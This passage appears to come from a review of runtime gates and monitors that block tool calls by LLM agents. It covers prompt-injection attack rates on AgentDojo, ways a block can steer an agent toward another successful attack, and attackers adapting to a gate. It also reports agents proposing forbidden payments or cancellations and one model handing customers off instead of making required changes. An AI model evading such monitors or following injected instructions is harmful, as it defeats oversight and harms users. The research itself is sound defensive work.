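When MENTOR blocks an action, it also recommends a useful next step. For example, if a company's travel manual requires the agent to check the distance before it books anything, and the agent proposes a booking first, MENTOR blocks the booking and recommends the distance check. It also prevents the agent from declaring the task finished while the booking is outstanding, though it can't make the booking succeed. MENTOR uses a language model to interpret the request and some tool results when determining the next step, which adds a source of error. In Anand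 and colleagues' tests, small open models with this guidance followed the manuals better than proprietary models without it.

Since some agents never find an acceptable call, designers usually limit the number of retries. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a gate that, once the retries run out, blocks the call permanently and sends the full history to a person. *AgentVisor* (2026) gives the agent a structured explanation and one chance to revise, then executes the revised call immediately, so it enforces the rule only on the first attempt.

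Better explanations don't help an agent if the rules forbid something its task requires. In another test, *LEANGUARD* let agents read data but not change it. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telephone company's tasks, which required no changes, agents did as well as before. Most of the drop in completed tasks therefore came from the choice of permissions.

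### Ray's reruns with a gate in place

Ray measured the whole effect of a gate by running an agent with the gate in place, so that each block could influence what the agent did next. The agent used a 7-billion-parameter model and worked through AgentDojo's banking, messaging, travel and office tasks while exposed to injected instructions meant to redirect it. Ray tested two gates. The stricter one used a 3-billion-parameter language model as its judge, with a threshold of 0.5, and the more lenient one used a 7-billion-parameter judge, with a threshold of 0.7. Each condition covered 949 episodes.

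| | No gate | Lenient gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Successful attacks | 45 | 30 | 4 |
| User tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The strict gate prevented most attacks, but it did so by blocking nearly every call. In the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it blocked 85% of calls and reduced task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lenient gate interfered little with the tasks, but its overall effect on attacks was not statistically significant.

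Ray then reran the three groups of tasks in which attacks had succeeded and compared outcomes for 389 combinations of task and attack. With the strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was absent and 5 succeeded only when it was present. With the lenient gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that a block can redirect the agent to a path where a different attack step gets through.

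That is plausible, but some of these cases may be random variation. On the same 389 combinations, 45 attacks succeeded against the agent without a gate in the first experiment and 38 in the second. Comparing two runs without a gate, combination by combination, would show how often the outcome changes by chance. The 22 attacks that succeeded only with the lenient gate are hard to interpret without that comparison.

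### Why logs recorded without a gate cannot predict its effect

An easier test would apply the gate to logs of past runs and count the calls it would have blocked. This would measure false blocks on those calls, but it wouldn't predict how the agent will behave once the gate is in use.

Suppose two versions of the payments assistant each propose a transfer above the cap. Without a gate, the money moves and both sessions end, so their logs are identical. If a gate refuses the transfer, one version tells the user and stops, while the other proposes a new forbidden payment. The logs don't show this difference because they were recorded without a gate. Ray uses a pair of systems like this to prove that no method can reliably determine, from such logs and the judge's scores alone, how much a gate must interfere to keep an agent safe.

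How the agent reacts to a block also affects which gate is best. In an example that Ray calculates exactly, an agent gets one retry after a block. The retry always receives the same score from the judge, but it is a violation 60% of the time if the blocked call had a high score and only 2% of the time if it had a low one. A gate that remembers the first score can keep the risk per episode to 5% while blocking an average of 0.55 legitimate calls. A gate that applies one fixed threshold to both calls has to block an average of 1.14 to keep the risk at the same level.

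A judge's accuracy on a fixed list of examples can also be misleading. In Ray's test of 23 judges, none was significantly better than Gemma-2-9B. But when he used it to gate a running agent's calls, it did not significantly reduce attacks at any of the three thresholds he tried. On the banking tasks, the strictest threshold blocked 35% of calls and lowered task completion from 41% to 33%, but attacks fell only from 12 to 9 out of 144. Lower thresholds might have stopped more attacks, but would probably have reduced task completion further. *OSGuard* (2026) tests the same guard both on single actions and in full task runs, so developers can check whether the results agree.

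### When blocking raises task success

Reddy and colleagues, by contrast, found that the agent completed more tasks when their four gates checked changes to airline bookings against the database.

| Airline simulation, gpt-4o-mini | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| Success over 50 tasks, 5 attempts each | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| The same tasks, 15 new attempts each | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something | 13.8% | 33.1% |
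| 24 tasks in which no gate did | 46.7% | 51.7% |
| Probability of success in all five attempts | 8.0% | 26.0% |

Most of the improvement came from tasks in which a gate intervened, as one would expect if the gates caused it. The smaller difference in the other tasks could be due to chance. The newer model gpt-5.2 also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers ran that experiment only once.

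Blocking helped because the airline's tools do not refuse forbidden changes themselves, and a single wrongful cancellation makes the task fail. After a block, the task could still be completed. Ray's attacks, by contrast, had goals separate from the user's task, so blocking them did not help the agent finish it. His strict gate also blocked many calls the agent needed, while the airline gate responsible for most of the improvement made no false blocks.

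Reddy and colleagues looked for the limits of the effect in two other settings. In a simulated shop, where the tools already blocked most forbidden changes, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8% across 64 runs, a difference that could be due to chance. They attribute most of the drop to a bug that made a gate reject corrected calls. In a benchmark of general tool use, their gate blocked nothing in 200 cases, and the success rate hardly changed.

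Correct blocks may cause an agent to fail some tasks. When researchers removed five gates one at a time, task success fell when they removed the cancellation gate but rose when they removed any of the other four, including one that had blocked correctly all nine times it fired. A company might still keep that gate because it enforces a real rule, but enforcing a correct rule may not improve performance.

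### A plan to fall back on

Soteria is designed to make recovery easier by giving the agent a plan before it starts. A model writes the plan in a small programming language, and a verifier checks that every path through it follows the rules and can't get stuck. If the check fails, the model gets a diagnosis and can try again, up to eight times. The agent then works from the remaining steps of the plan, and a monitor checks every call. If the agent tries to cancel a booking before checking whether any of its flights have departed, the monitor blocks the cancellation and the plan shows the missing step.

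If the planner runs out of attempts, the agent works from the best partly verified plan, and the monitor still checks its calls. Soteria's developers tested the system with four models on 207 tasks. The table gives the results for the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6.

| Benchmark | Completed, no gate | Completed without a violation, no gate | Completed with Soteria, no violations | Model cost per task, without → with |
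|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64% | 52% | 88% | $0.32 → $0.80 |
| Shop | 54% | 47% | 90% | $0.37 → $0.64 |
| Toolathlon | 30% | 12% | 19% | $0.97 → $0.43 |

The large gains in the shop came mainly from the plan. Without it, Opus often collected all the necessary information but then passed the customer to a human employee instead of making the required change. It attempted the change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one. With Soteria, the plan specified what to change and when.

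One experiment added the components one at a time. With Gemini 3 Flash on the airline tasks, the agent still committed 22 violations when it had only the verified plan, because it did not always follow the plan. Adding the monitor removed all of them, and the agent still completed 62% of tasks. As with Agent-C, the absence of violations follows from the design.

Soteria's advantage over a simpler gate is less certain than the main results suggest. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini and a smaller planning budget, Soteria completed an average of 50.8% of airline tasks without a violation, compared with 48.0% for AgentSpec and 35.2% for no gate. The margins of error for Soteria and AgentSpec overlap. On Toolathlon, Soteria completed fewer tasks than the unguarded Opus agent when tasks completed with violations are counted.

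Soteria should therefore help most with standard procedures, such as refunds and cancellations, whose steps a developer can describe in advance. It makes a new plan each time the customer speaks, which explains why conversations cost more. On Toolathlon, where one plan per task was enough, the agent wasted fewer steps and the cost fell.

### What should a test report?

Ray proposes a minimum standard for reporting tests of gates. Under it, a report begins with the gate's rules, the predicates whose answers the gate takes as given, and the data the gate trusts. Testers should also count violations with something other than the gate's own rules. *LEANGUARD* executed no call that its rules forbade, but a language model judge that compared the runs with the full written policies still found violations in 6.5% of runs, down from 9.7% without a gate. The judge makes mistakes, but its result suggests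 that the rules may not cover the whole policy.

When a judge can make mistakes, Ray asks for its miss and false-block rates at the threshold in use, with margins of error. An overall accuracy score is not enough, because two judges with the same score can have very different error rates at the threshold a developer needs. If a gate meets its safety target only by blocking everything, the developers should say so.

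Testers also need to state whether the agent learns of a block and what the message contains. Reddy and colleagues' gates gave a reason for each rejection, and they acknowledge that these reasons may account for some of the improvement. To find out, they would have needed to test a version that rejected without giving reasons.

The main comparison should run the same tasks with and without the gate, several times each, and report both completed tasks and prevented violations. The measured benefit also depends on which tasks are chosen. Reddy and colleagues' gates raised the success rate by 12.4 percentage points on the full set of tasks, but by 30 points on eight tasks selected because they provoked the violations the gates target. Reddy and colleagues also used the same tasks to design and test the gates, so they recommend another test on tasks not used in the design.

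A benchmark's scoring program may need changes before it can test a gate fairly. The program Reddy and colleagues used replays the agent's recorded calls in a fresh copy of the database, where there is no gate. A forbidden cancellation that the gate had blocked would have gone through during scoring, so the researchers first removed blocked calls from the record.

Finally, some testers should adapt their attacks to the gate's responses. In Ray's theory, the attacker knows how the judge assigns scores and what the threshold is, and can change tactics at every step. His main experiment used one fixed misleading text, so it gives only a lower bound on the damage such an attacker could do. A fixed suite like the one for AEGIS has the same weakness. Testers who can read the rules, observe what the gate blocks and revise their attempts are more likely to find cases the rules don't cover. If they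 find none, the developers should still report what the testers knew and how long they tried, because a month of failed attempts is much stronger evidence than an afternoon of them.
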